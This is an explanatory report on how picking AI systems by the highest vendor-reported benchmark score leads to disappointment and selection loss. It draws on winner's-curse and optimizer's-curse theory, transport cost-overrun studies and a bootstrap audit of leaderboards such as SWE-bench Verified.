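# The winner's curse in choosing AI systems by vendor-reported test results

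## What does a buyer rely on when a vendor reports a test score?

Vendors of artificial intelligence (AI) systems publish test results for their own products, and buyers use those results to compare products they have not yet tried. Suppose a company wants a system that fixes bugs in its software. Five vendors report scores of 81, 79, 78, 74 and 70 percent on the same programming test, and the company buys the system that scored 81. A system can score high because it is good, but also because of luck or a flattering way of running the test, and picking the highest score selects for all three. As a result, an option chosen for having the highest estimate tends to turn out worse than that estimate, an effect called the winner's curse.

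### Benchmarks, leaderboards and harnesses

The tests that vendors report are mostly benchmarks. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) adds that a community of researchers typically chooses it as a shared way of comparing models. A typical recent example is DeepSWE, from the company Datacurve. According to the research group Epoch AI, it consists of 113 programming tasks drawn from 91 open-source projects. Datacurve wrote the tasks from scratch to make them less likely to appear in systems' training data, and a hand-written program checks whether each piece of repaired software behaves as it should. Each system attempts every task four times, and its score is the share of attempts that pass.

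A leaderboard is a public table that ranks systems by their scores on a benchmark. The benchmark's maker often maintains it. The ARC Prize Foundation, for example, runs ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a system must work out the rules of unfamiliar games. In late November 2026, ARC Prize listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%.

A test score depends on both the model and its harness, which is the software, prompts, tools and computing budget the tester surrounds the model with. The harness also determines what the model remembers from one request to the next, as The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains. In September 2026 ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses and published both sets of results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard harness gives every vendor's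 model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Astra's best score was 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in the other. The score also depended heavily on the effort setting, which governs how long the model reasons. At low effort, Astra scored 17.5% in the standard harness. OpenAI had already reported that the harness greatly affected an earlier model's scores in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

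Who runs the test also matters. It may be the benchmark's maker or an independent firm such as Artificial Analysis, whose page *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranks that model first of 74 on the firm's own index. Very often it is the vendor. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for that model, says in its notes that each score is the highest at any effort setting. The notes add that OpenAI ran its own models in its research environment or through its programming interface, where output may differ slightly from ChatGPT's. Vendors also mix sources within one table. According to Tenten, an agency that blogs about developer tools, Meta reported 75.4% on DeepSWE for its Muse Spark 1.3 from its own run and took its rivals' figures from Datacurve's leaderboard, where the best score was 74%. Meta's lead of about one point therefore comes from comparing scores from two different testers.

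### How scores reach buyers

Vendors use test scores in their advertising. OpenAI's launch page calls Astra its best model "for software engineering to date" above a table in which Astra scores 74.1% on DeepSWE, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 73.8% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 73.7%. DeepSWE has 113 tasks, each worth about 0.9 points, so less than half a task separates the three models. The page also includes results in which Astra trails, such as the Artificial Analysis index. Some vendors also build the tests they report. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.2, Fortune (2025) repeated the company's results on GDPval, a test of professional tasks that OpenAI built, and presented them as being of interest to enterprise customers. GPT-5.2 scored 70.9%, against 59.6% for the best Anthropic model and 53.3% for Google's.

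US agencies that buy large language models must now ask the vendor for a model, system or data card, a summary document that often includes benchmark scores. The requirement comes from *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget. The memorandum is meant to check that models are truthful and politically neutral, but a footnote lets agencies use the same disclosures more broadly to evaluate offers if the solicitation includes suitable criteria. Hickok (2026) criticized the memorandum for allowing vendors to evaluate themselves.

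It is less certain how heavily buyers rely on the scores. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *More than Marketing?*, interviewed 19 people who build, study or choose AI models. All of them used benchmarks to compare models, but few treated a score as an absolute measure of what a model could do. They were more likely to reject a model for a poor score than to choose one for a good score. One developer had never seen anyone make a critical decision based on a benchmark. Similarly, enterprise buyers surveyed in Fortune (2026) wanted tools that connect to their existing systems more than they wanted smarter models.

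The company that simply buys the top score is a simplification, and probably a harsh one, but more careful buyers still face the problem. A buyer who uses published scores only to cut twenty candidates to three will still tend to keep systems with overstated scores and drop those with understated ones. Hardy and colleagues found that buyers trust scores for comparisons but distrust them as absolute measures. This protects them only against inflation that raises all scores by about the same amount.

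### The four parts of a reported score

To separate the kinds of inflation it helps to write a vendor's published figure as a sum:

**reported score = q + c + b + e**

All the parts are in percentage points.

- **True quality, q**, is the score the system would earn on an unlimited supply of the buyer's own kind of task. If the system would fix 66 of every 100 faults that the company could ever hand it, q is 66.
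- **The common shift, c**, is the amount by which the test flatters every vendor's system equally. If the test's faults are easier than the company's, and every system scores 6 points higher on them for that reason, c is 6.
- **Vendor-specific overstatement, b**, is the further amount by which one vendor's score exceeds true quality because of how the score was produced or chosen. If one vendor gains 7 points from a harness that the company will not have, b is 7 for that vendor.
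- **Sampling noise, e**, is random error from the limited number of tasks. If a system happens to draw tasks that suit it and scores 2 points above its long-run average, e is 2.

The definition of b does not require bad faith. A vendor may publish only the best of several results, but it may also just have tuned its own system more carefully than anyone else's. And b is not always positive. Astra's two results on ARC-AGI-3 differ by 37 points, but not all of that gap is overstatement. A buyer who will run Astra with preserved reasoning and condensed conversations may learn more from the higher result, and for that buyer the lower one understates the system. The usefulness of a published score depends on how closely the set-up behind it matches the buyer's own.

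The size of e depends on the number of tasks. If a system truly solves 70% of tasks and is run once through 113 of them, its score has a standard error (the typical random error) of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 113), or about 4.3 points. Repeated runs reduce this somewhat, but they cannot remove the luck of which 113 tasks the test contains. If all vendors are tested on the same tasks, part of that luck is common to them and belongs in c.

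The sum has two limits. First, the split between c and b is partly arbitrary, since 3 points of overstatement by every vendor is the same as a common shift of 3. Only differences in b between vendors can affect a choice. Second, the sum works best for scores in the middle of the range, because scores cannot exceed 100 and the parts do not simply add up near that ceiling. On ARC-AGI-3, where the leaders score between 97 and 100%, further inflation would mostly narrow the gaps between systems.

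The buyer sees only the total. Here is one set of hidden parts that would produce the five scores from the opening example:

| Vendor | Reported score | q | c | b | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 81 | 66 | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| B | 79 | 72 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 78 | 71 | 6 | 2 | −1 |
| D | 74 | 69 | 6 | 0 | −1 |
| E | 70 | 63 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

The company buys from A, whose system is really the second worst of the five.

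### Disappointment and selection loss

That purchase hurts the company in two ways. It expected a quality of 81 and gets 66. This 15-point gap is its *disappointment*, the chosen system's reported score minus its true quality, which equals c + b + e for that system. The company could also have bought B's system, which has a true quality of 72. The 6-point difference is its *selection loss*, the true quality of the best system on offer minus that of the system chosen.

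A buyer can be disappointed without any selection loss. Suppose vendor X's system has a true quality of 70 and vendor Y's has 64, and the test overstates both by 10 points with no other error. X reports 80, Y reports 74, and the buyer chooses X. The disappointment is 10 points, but the selection loss is zero because X's system is better. With any number of vendors, adding 10 points to every score disappoints the buyer but doesn't change which system they choose.

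Now suppose there is no common shift, but X's vendor tested its system in a harness that lowered its score by 8 points. X's reported score is 62 when it should be 70, while Y's reported score of 64 is accurate. The buyer chooses Y. Disappointment is zero because Y performs as reported, but the buyer has lost 6 points of quality. Unlike disappointment, this selection loss does not show up in use, so the buyer will probably never discover it unless somebody tests the systems it turned down.

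The algebra is short. Subtract X's reported score from Y's and c cancels:

**difference in reported scores = difference in q + difference in b + difference in e**

Y therefore wins wrongly only when its advantage in b + e exceeds X's advantage in q, so the selection loss is at most the winner's b + e minus the best system's. In the five-vendor example, A's b + e is 9 and B's is 1, so the limit was 8 points and the actual loss was 6.

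A shift common to all vendors' scores (c) doesn't affect the choice between vendors, but it can still mislead a company about whether to buy at all. If the company needs a score of at least 75% for automation to pay for itself, inflated scores may lead it to buy a system when it should have bought none, or to lay off staff it still needs. This is a reason to distrust scores as absolute measures, as the people Hardy and colleagues interviewed did. Those people trusted relative comparisons, which c doesn't affect but which b, the shift that differs between vendors, can distort.

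### Where the winner's curse comes from

The idea of the winner's curse came from Ed Capen, Robert Clapp and William Campbell, who worked for the oil company Arco. AAPG Explorer's *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'* recounts that Arco had once won everything it bid on in a sale of drilling leases and was short of money for a couple of years afterwards. In their 1971 paper on competitive bidding, the three men tried to explain why companies earned so little on leases won at auction.

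*The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) brought the argument to a wider audience of economists. Several companies bid for a tract whose oil is worth the same to all of them. Their experts' estimates of that worth are right on average but vary a great deal. The company with the highest estimate tends to bid the most, so the winner tends to be the company that overestimated the most. This gets worse as the number of bidders grows, and Capen and his colleagues wrote that a company that won against 50 others should feel ill.

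Thaler distinguished two versions of the curse. In the first, the winner pays more than the tract is worth. In the second, milder version, the winner may still make a profit, but the tract is worth less than the winner's experts estimated. This second version is what this report calls disappointment.

A classroom experiment by Max Bazerman and William Samuelson, which Thaler describes, shows that the curse does not depend on general optimism. Business students bid for jars of coins and other objects, each jar worth $8. Their average estimate was only $5.13, yet the average winning bid was $10.01. Evidence from oil leases is more mixed. One analysis of 1,223 leases in the Gulf of Mexico found an average loss of $192,128 per lease. Another, with different assumptions about interest rates and oil prices, found that the companies made money, although 12 of 18 large bidders would have made more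 by bidding less. The formal model in *On Competitive Bidding* (1975) supported the engineers' hypothesis, but according to *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse*, a survey of the field, economists have often hotly debated whether the effect exists. Skeptics question whether experienced bidders fail to allow for it, since a fully rational bidder would lower its bid in advance.

Buying an AI system differs from bidding for an oil tract in ways that affect the remedy. An oil company overpays because its own estimate was wrong, and the tract is worth the same to everyone. A buyer of AI usually faces a posted price and chooses among several products of unequal quality. OpenAI, for example, charges every standard customer of its programming interface $10 per million input tokens (word fragments) for Astra. The buyer can therefore choose the wrong product, or choose the right one and expect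 too much of it. Decision analysts call the version without an auction the optimizer's curse.

The other difference is who makes the estimate. An oil company's geologists work for the bidder and have no obvious reason to want it to overpay. An AI vendor is more likely to make a sale if its reported score is high, so b need not average out to zero, and it may be largest for whichever vendor tries hardest to raise its score. An oil company that fears the curse can lower its bid. An AI buyer who subtracts 10 points from every vendor's score will be less disappointed but will still buy from A, because the ranking stays the same.

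## Why does the top scorer disappoint even when every vendor is honest?

Suppose no vendor gains anything from its set-up or choice of results, so b is zero for all of them, and the test is exactly as hard as the buyer's own work, so c is zero too. A reported score is then true quality plus sampling noise, q + e, and the noise averages zero. A buyer who chose a vendor at random would, on average, get the quality the vendor reported, but a buyer who picks the highest score will, on average, get less than that score suggests.

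### The curse from noise alone

James Smith and Robert Winkler described this effect in their 2006 paper *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their simplest example, three options each have a true value of zero, and an analyst estimates each one separately. The estimates are right on average, and their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Because the options are equal, the highest estimate is the one with the most favorable error, and it is too high by 0.85 on average.

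The amount by which the winner's score is too high grows in proportion to the standard error. In the previous section, a test of 113 tasks had a standard error of about 4.3 points for a system that solves 70% of them. If three equally good systems are each tested on their own random set of 113 tasks, the winner's score will be too high by 0.85 × 4.3, or about 3.7 points, on average.

More options make it worse. Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019), which reprint Smith and Winkler's example, give the general calculation. If F(v) is the chance that one estimate falls below some value v, the chance that all n estimates fall below it is F(v) multiplied by itself n times. That is also the chance that the highest estimate falls below v, and the average of this distribution is the expected maximum. For bell-shaped errors and equally good systems it works out as follows:

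| Systems compared | Winner's average overstatement, in standard errors | In points, 113 tasks | In points, 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 5.0 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 6.6 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 8.1 | 3.8 |

The overstatement grows with the number of systems compared, but the growth slows quickly. Going from 2 systems to 5 adds 0.60 standard errors, while going from 10 to 20 adds only 0.33. A buyer can't do much about the number of vendors. The number of tasks matters more, because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of that number, so four times as many tasks halve the overstatement.

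Equal systems are a special case, but Ben-Haim gives a short proof that the curse doesn't depend on it. Call the system with the highest reported score W and the system with the highest true quality T. They may or may not be the same. Then:

**reported(W) − q(W) ≥ reported(W) − q(T) ≥ reported(T) − q(T)**

The first step holds because T's true quality is at least as high as W's, and the second because W's reported score is at least as high as T's. The left side is the buyer's disappointment, and the right side is the noise in T's score. That noise averages zero because T is the best system whatever the test shows. Average disappointment therefore cannot be negative, and it is positive whenever noise has some chance of putting the wrong system on top.

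The same terms show how disappointment relates to selection loss. With b and c at zero:

**average disappointment = average selection loss + average lead of W's reported score over T's**

The last term is never negative, so when vendors are honest and the test is fair, the average selection loss is at most as large as the average disappointment, and usually much smaller. Smith and Winkler also worked out what happens when the three options have different, evenly spaced true values. An error in their simulation made the published disappointment figures too low, so the table below uses the corrected figures from Smith and Winkler (2007), *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*. The table's last column follows from the same set-up, and everything except the probability is in standard errors.

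| Gap between neighboring options | Chance of choosing the best | Average disappointment | Average selection loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 50% | 0.78 | 0.27 |
| 1.0 | 73% | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| 2.0 | 92% | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| 3.0 | 98% | 0.07 | 0.05 |

Disappointment is largest when the systems are equally good and shrinks as the gap between them grows, because a clearly better system doesn't need luck to win. Selection loss is small when the systems are nearly equal, because the buyer often picks the wrong one but loses little by it, and also when they are far apart, because the buyer rarely picks the wrong one. It peaks at a gap of a little under one standard error, where it is only about a third of a standard error, or about 1.4 points on the 113-task test.

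Noise alone mostly gives the buyer wrong expectations and does less harm to the choice itself. If all the scores are equally noisy and the buyer knows nothing else about the vendors, the top scorer is still the best bet, but the buyer should expect it to perform below its score. The section on discounts covers how far below.

### Cost overruns: deception or selection?

Governments have the same problem when they choose which roads and railways to build, and there is a longer record of how their choices turned out. They pick projects partly on forecasts of cost and benefit, and the finished projects tend to cost more and deliver less than forecast. Researchers disagree about whether the forecasters are to blame.

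Bent Flyvbjerg, then at Oxford, made the best-known case that they are. *Survival of the Un-fittest* (2013, first published in 2009) covers 258 transport projects in 20 countries. Rail projects cost 44.7% more than estimated on average, bridges and tunnels 33.8% more, and roads 20.4% more. Nine out of ten projects overran. New railways carried about half the passengers that planners had forecast.

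Flyvbjerg considers three explanations. The first is honest error, which he rejects for two reasons. Honest errors should scatter around zero, and the errors in these cost estimates don't. Forecasters should also have improved as their data and methods got better, yet their estimates were no more accurate at the end of the 70-year period than at the start. The second is unconscious optimism, but he doubts that a whole profession could fail to notice its own optimism for decades. The third is deliberate misrepresentation by people who want their projects funded. As direct evidence, he cites interviews for an earlier British study, in which a local transport planner said that planners often know the real costs but find it hard to pass them on to politicians and private partners who know that high costs would reduce the chance of national funding. Martin Wachs reported similar findings from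 transit planning in the United States.

Honest forecast errors can average zero across all proposed projects but not across the ones governments build, because governments don't pick projects at random. They favor projects that look cheap and useful, and some projects look that way because of a lucky error in the forecast. In *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013) prove for a very general model that the projects that go ahead fall short of their forecasts on average. The model assumes that forecasts are right on average across all candidate projects and that a good forecast makes a project more likely to go ahead. Other considerations may affect the decision too.

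To see how large the effect could be, Eliasson and Fosgerau ran simulations on 461 road and rail projects that had competed for a place in Sweden's 2010–2021 investment plan. They treated each project's official cost and benefit as the truth and added random errors to produce honest but noisy forecasts. Then they selected the 100 projects with the highest forecast benefit-cost ratios. When the errors had a standard deviation of 30%, the selected projects had average cost overruns and benefit shortfalls of about 15%, and these rose to about 30% when the standard deviation was 50%.

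Tougher competition increased the gap. Another simulation copied the list until it had 4,610 candidates, set the standard deviation to 40%, and selected only a tenth of the projects. Costs were then underestimated by almost 40% and benefits overestimated by almost 30%. If a disappointed buyer reacts by demanding higher scores, the systems that qualify will be better on average but will fall further short of their scores.

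An earlier review of 21 studies had found average cost overruns of between 0 and 50%, so selection among honest forecasts could produce overruns as large as those observed. Eliasson and Fosgerau accept that there is substantial evidence of deception, and write that they can refute Flyvbjerg's argument but not his conclusion. Their proof does not affect the evidence from interviews. Selection could explain the lack of improvement over 70 years if forecasts stayed about as noisy as before, or if competition for funds became tougher while forecasts improved, but neither has been shown.

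Later data from Sweden give this explanation some support. If selection causes the overruns, final costs should exceed the estimate that got the project chosen, and later estimates should be roughly right. *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects* (Eliasson, 2024) followed Swedish projects from their first appearance in the national investment plan. The government rarely cancels a project once it is in the plan, so the early estimate is in effect the one that gets it chosen. Costs rose by almost 60% on average between that estimate and the decision to start building. For 276 projects finished between 2004 and 2022, final costs were on average only 4% above the estimate made at that decision, and the median overrun was 1%.

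Selection would produce that pattern, but other explanations fit it too. A town that wants a new road has most to gain from a low figure early on, before anyone has studied the project closely. Eliasson points out that projects also grow during planning, because people find it easier to add things than to remove them. Costs rose by 20% or less for half the projects, but enormously for a few. Eliasson suggests that the early estimates reflect a project's most likely cost, not its average cost. Such an estimate is honest, but it will be too low on average when a few projects run far over. He also notes that the Swedish Transport Administration, which plans and builds the projects, has no particular incentive to understate their costs.

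### What a buyer can conclude about honesty

A company whose new AI system falls short of its reported score has learned little about whether the vendor was honest. Repeated shortfalls don't settle the matter either, because a buyer who always picks the top score will be disappointed on average in every round, even if all the vendors are honest.

The size of the shortfall is more informative. Take the company from the opening example, which expected 81 and got 66. Suppose the test had 113 tasks, drawn separately for each of five vendors, and the company has since measured the system's true quality precisely. If the five systems were equally good and only noise affected their scores, a shortfall of 15 points or more would occur about once in 800 purchases. The company can safely conclude that something besides luck inflated the score. This could be the common shift, which was 6 points in the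 example. Once the company allows for that shift, 9 points remain. Luck alone would produce a shortfall that large about once in 11 purchases, so the remainder is only grounds for suspicion. In the example, 7 of those 9 points were vendor-specific overstatement.

The company would learn more by also retesting the systems it turned down. With five equally good systems and no inflation, new tests would lower the winner's score by about 5.0 points on average and raise the other four by about 1.3 points each. If all five scores fall by a similar amount, the original test was too easy or too familiar. To detect overstatement by one vendor, the company needs several tests, because noise varies from test to test while a flattering harness raises its vendor's score on every one. If a vendor's figures repeatedly exceed independent measurements by more than its rivals' figures do, luck is probably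 not the only reason.

Even then, the company has evidence of b, which isn't the same as evidence of lying. Showing intent requires the kind of evidence Flyvbjerg got from his interviews, such as testimony or internal documents. A system that performs as reported is also weak evidence that its vendor was honest, because a vendor that overstates by 5 points and has 5 points of bad luck on the test will deliver exactly what it reported.

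### How large the curse is on real leaderboards

The calculations so far assume independent errors and, in most cases, equally good systems, but real leaderboards have neither. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much luck inflates the top scores on 14 benchmarks for language models. Its test case is SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software problems from 12 open-source projects. At the end of February 2026, the benchmark's leaderboard had 173 entries, each combining a model with a harness.

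Nobody knows the true quality of these entries, so Xu and colleagues used a bootstrap, a method that estimates sampling error by drawing new samples from the data at hand. It works like this:

1. Make a table of results with a row for each task and a column for each entry. For SWE-bench Verified it has 500 rows and 173 columns.
2. Draw 268 rows at random to make a smaller test. Put each row back after drawing it, so that the same task can come up twice. Keep the rows whole, so that a task that was hard for everybody stays hard for everybody.
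3. Rank the entries on this smaller test. Take the winner's score on it and subtract the same entry's score on all 500 tasks. The difference is how much the winner gained from the luck of the draw.
4. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences.
5. Multiply the average by √(268/500), or about 0.73, because a small test is noisier than the full one. Subtract the result from the top score on the real leaderboard.

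The full set of 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks stands in for the unlimited supply that would reveal true quality, and the small test stands in for the benchmark. On average, the winner of a small test scored about 1.5 points higher on that test than on the full set. Step 5 scales this gap down to 1.12.

The size of the small test is a compromise. An ordinary bootstrap would draw 500 rows, but it would underestimate the inflation because it treats the gaps between the leading entries as real, though they are partly luck. A smaller draw adds noise that hides small gaps, so near-ties count as ties. If the draw is too small, the noise also hides genuine differences, and the inflation estimate is too high. The researchers set the size at the number of tasks raised to the power 0.9, which gives 268 for 500 tasks.

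Across the 14 benchmarks, the method lowered the top score by between 0.09 and 3.86 points, and by more than 1 point on seven of them. Half of them are shown here:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Entries | Top score | Reduction | Entries in top tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildBench v2 (requests from real users) | 988 | 63 | 79.8 | 0.1 | 2 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (following instructions) | 805 | 208 | 77.8 | 0.5 | 3 |
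| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 500 | 173 | 79.2 | 0.9 | 13 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual (software repair) | 300 | 14 | 72.7 | 1.5 | 9 |
| Tau2 Retail (customer service) | 114 | 7 | 84.2 | 2.2 | 5 |
| Tau2 Telecom (customer service) | 114 | 7 | 98.3 | 0.2 | 1 |
| LiveBench (following instructions) | 50 | 81 | 86.8 | 3.9 | 19 |

Small tests generally have the largest reductions, as the theory predicts. The two Tau2 benchmarks have the same number of tasks and entries, yet the reduction is more than ten times as large for Retail as for Telecom. Telecom has a clear leader, which came first in 94% of the small tests, and its score is near 100%, which leaves little room for noise.

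The last column groups entries that the benchmark can't reliably distinguish. For each entry, Xu and colleagues found the range covering the middle 80% of its ranks in the small tests. Entries belong to the same tier if their ranges all have at least one rank in common. On SWE-bench Verified, 13 of the 173 entries share the top tier. The two entries tied for first place, at 79.2%, came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the small tests, and the third-place entry came first in 26.4%. A buyer would lose very little information by treating these three as equally good.

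The inflation is also large compared with the typical gain from one record to the next. During 2025 the top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times, by a median of 0.8 points. Seven of those gains were smaller than 0.9 points, the estimated inflation of the leaders' scores. None of the seven, taken alone, is good evidence that the new leader was better than the old one. The gains may still have been real, since the estimate comes from the February 2026 leaderboard and not from the day of each record.

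### Does the correction work?

Xu and colleagues checked their correction by splitting each benchmark's tasks into two random halves. They picked the top entry on the first half, then looked up its score on the second, where it had no advantage from having been picked. The top entry's first-half score was higher than its second-half score by an average of 2.38 points across all 14 benchmarks, with 200 splits of each. After the correction, the average error was 0.73 points. These errors are larger than those on the full benchmarks because half a test is noisier than a whole one.

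Despite the average improvement, the correction failed on some benchmarks. On the LiveBench instruction benchmark, it removed only 4.6 points of a 7.8-point error, leaving the winner's score more than 3 points too high. On Tau2 Telecom and the pooled LiveBench tasks, it turned a small overstatement into a larger understatement. Both have a clear leader whose score needed hardly any correction.

In a second check, the researchers simulated 100 leaderboards modeled on SWE-bench Verified, for which they knew every entry's true quality. The winner's score was 1.41 points too high on average, and the correction reduced this to 0.21. But the winner's typical error on a single leaderboard, in either direction, fell only from 1.97 points to 1.55. The correction removes most of the bias from picking the top score, but a buyer can't use it to determine whether a particular winner was lucky.

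### Why the inflation is under one point and not five

The 0.9-point figure for SWE-bench Verified is surprisingly low. An entry that scores 79.2% on 500 tasks has a standard error of about 1.8 points. The expected maximum of 173 independent errors is about 2.7 standard errors, so if all the entries were equally good, the winner's score should be about 4.9 points too high. Even if only the 13 entries in the top tier could have won, the winner's score should be about 3.0 points too high.

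One reason for the difference is that all the entries face the same tasks. A two-option example in Smith and Winkler's paper, which Ben-Haim also reprints, shows how this helps. Two options are equally good, and each estimate is either too high or too low by the same amount. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is too high, and the buyer will pick one that is. If the errors always go in the same direction, both estimates are too high half the time and both are too low the other half. The two estimates are then always equal, so choosing between them doesn't inflate the buyer's expectations.

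Tasks on a shared benchmark work in a similar way. Luck that all the entries share is part of c, and only tasks that one entry solves and another doesn't can change their order. Suppose two entries are equally good and both solve 79.2% of tasks. If their successes were independent, they would disagree on about 33% of the tasks, and the higher of their two scores would be about 1.0 points too high on average. If they disagreed on only 10%, the higher score would be about 0.6 points too high on average. Leading entries probably tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. At least three of the top seven on SWE-bench Verified ran on the same model, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus, with different harnesses. On 28 of the 500 tasks, all 173 entries had the same result.

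The other reason is that the entries aren't equally good. Most of the 173 are too weak to reach first place however lucky they are, so they add nothing to the winner's expected luck. Xu and colleagues illustrate this by simulating two models with independent results on 500 tasks. When the true success rates are 50.0% and 50.5%, the winner's score is 1.25 points too high on average, and the worse model wins 43% of the time. When the rates are 50% and 60%, the overstatement is less than 0.01 points.

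Part of the gap also comes from how the researchers report their estimate. The correction for first place alone is 1.12 points, but because two entries were tied, they averaged the corrections for first and second place, which gives 0.90. Their choice of 268 tasks for the small tests is also cautious, since smaller draws would have given a first-place correction of up to 1.91 points. A reasonable range for the inflation at the top of this leaderboard is therefore about 1 to 2 points, well below 4.9.

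### What the audit leaves out

The method treats tasks as independent draws from one large pool, but the tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from only 12 projects, and an entry that handles one project well may do well on all of that project's tasks. When Xu and colleagues allowed for correlation between tasks from the same project, the first-place correction hardly changed, at 1.16 points, but the top tier shrank from 13 entries to 4. The size of the curse on SWE-bench Verified therefore looks fairly reliable, though the number of entries that share the lead looks much less so. On Tau2 Telecom, the same kind of check raised the correction from 0.18 to 1.05 points, but that result is rough because there were only three groups of tasks.

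The audit also treats each entry's answers as fixed. A model that attempts the same tasks twice will not solve exactly the same ones, and the bootstrap doesn't capture that variation because it only resamples existing results. A vendor that runs a test several times can report its best run, so luck can inflate its score by more than these estimates show.

Most importantly for a buyer, the corrections cover only sampling noise, the e in the formula. They don't account for systems that saw the test's tasks in training, developers who repeatedly tune their systems to the same test, vendors who publish only their best results, or differences between the benchmark's tasks and the buyer's own. All of these can raise the winner's score, and if they raise some vendors' scores more than others, they can also change who wins.

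## How much does picking the top score favor the vendor that overstated most?

When vendors differ in how much they overstate, the top score is due partly to quality, partly to overstatement and partly to luck. The contribution of each depends on how much the systems differ in quality, how much the vendors differ in overstatement, and how noisy the test is.

The calculation assumes that each vendor's q, b and e are independent of one another and of other vendors' values, and that each follows a bell curve (a normal distribution) with the same spread for every vendor. It also assumes that the buyer knows nothing about the vendors except their scores. The standard deviations of q, b and e are σq, σb and σe.

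Everything here is relative to the average vendor, so the common shift c drops out, and so does the average of b.

### Splitting the winner's lead

Independent variances add up, so the variance of the reported scores is σ² = σq² + σb² + σe². Suppose one system's score is s points above average. The expected part of that lead that comes from quality is:

**expected lead in q = s × σq² / σ²**

The same formula with σb² in the numerator gives the part that comes from overstatement, and with σe² it gives the part that comes from noise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proves the formula for a true value plus a single error, in a study of reward models, which are AI models that learn to predict which answers people will prefer. The formula extends to two errors because the sum of two independent normal errors is also normal.

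The formula also holds for the winner, because once the buyer knows a system's score, learning that no other system scored higher adds no information about what produced that score. The winner's expected lead is σ times the expected maximum in the previous section's table (1.16 for five vendors). This expected lead splits in proportion to the three variances.

Suppose five vendors compete, and the standard deviations are 3 points for quality, 2 for overstatement and 1 for noise. The variances, 9, 4 and 1, add up to 14, so the standard deviation of the reported scores (σ) is 3.74. On average, the winner's score is 1.163 × 3.74 = 4.35 points above the mean score.

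| Part | Variance | Share of lead | Points of lead | Largest of five, on average | Points of lead ÷ largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 9 | 64% | 2.80 | 3.49 | 80% |
| Overstatement | 4 | 29% | 1.24 | 2.33 | 53% |
| Noise | 1 | 7% | 0.31 | 1.16 | 27% |

The fifth column shows what a buyer would get by selecting on that part alone. A buyer who could see true quality would choose a system 3.49 points better than average. Picking the top score gains only 2.80, so the selection loss is 0.69 points. A buyer who looked for the biggest overstater would find one that overstates by 2.33 points more than average, and picking the top score leads to a little over half that much extra overstatement. The last column is also the correlation between each part and the reported score.

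The buyer's disappointment is larger because it includes the shortfall common to all the vendors. If the common shift is 6 points and the average vendor overstates by 2, the winner will fall short of its score by 6 + 2 + 1.24 + 0.31, or about 9.6 points. Only the last two terms come from picking the top score. The buyer would face the other 8 points of shortfall whichever system they chose.

How much does the result depend on σb? The next table varies it and leaves the other two standard deviations at 3 and 1.

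| σb | Quality gained | Winner's extra overstatement | Selection loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.31 | 0 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 3.16 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 2.80 | 1.24 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 2.40 | 2.40 | 1.09 |
| 4 | 2.05 | 3.65 | 1.44 |

Small differences in overstatement do little harm because quality and overstatement contribute to the winner's lead in proportion to their variances, which are the squares of their standard deviations. If the standard deviation of overstatement is a third that of quality, overstatement accounts for a ninth as much of the lead as quality does. Once overstatement varies more than quality, it makes up most of the lead. The selection loss grows more slowly, and even in the last row the buyer gets more than half of the possible gain in quality.

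Under these assumptions, adding vendors always gets the buyer a better system, though the winner also overstates by more. With 20 vendors instead of 5, every part of the lead grows by about 60%, so the winner is 4.49 points better than average and overstates by 2.00 points more than average.

### The chance of picking the wrong one of two

With two vendors, we can calculate how often the top scorer is also the larger overstater. This happens whenever the difference between their reported scores has the same sign as the difference between their overstatements. Both differences are normal with mean zero, and their correlation ρ is σb/σ, the same as the correlation between b and the reported score for a single vendor.

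The chance of that follows from a geometric argument:

1. Divide each difference by its standard deviation. The overstatement difference can then be written as ρX + √(1 − ρ²)Z, where X is the score difference and Z is an independent normal variable.
2. Plot X and Z as a point on a plane. Because they are independent and have the same spread, the point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the center.
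3. The directions in which both differences are positive form a wedge with an angle of π/2 + arcsin(ρ) radians. The directions in which both are negative form an identical wedge on the opposite side.
4. Add the two wedges and divide by the full circle, 2π.

**chance of the same sign = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π**

In the example, ρ for overstatement is 2/3.74, or 0.53, and the top scorer overstated more 68% of the time. For quality, ρ is 3/3.74, or 0.80, and the top scorer is the better system 80% of the time. (The ρ of 0.80 is a share of the possible gain, and it is close to the 80% probability only by coincidence.) If overstatement varied as much as quality, with a standard deviation of 3, both probabilities would be 74%.

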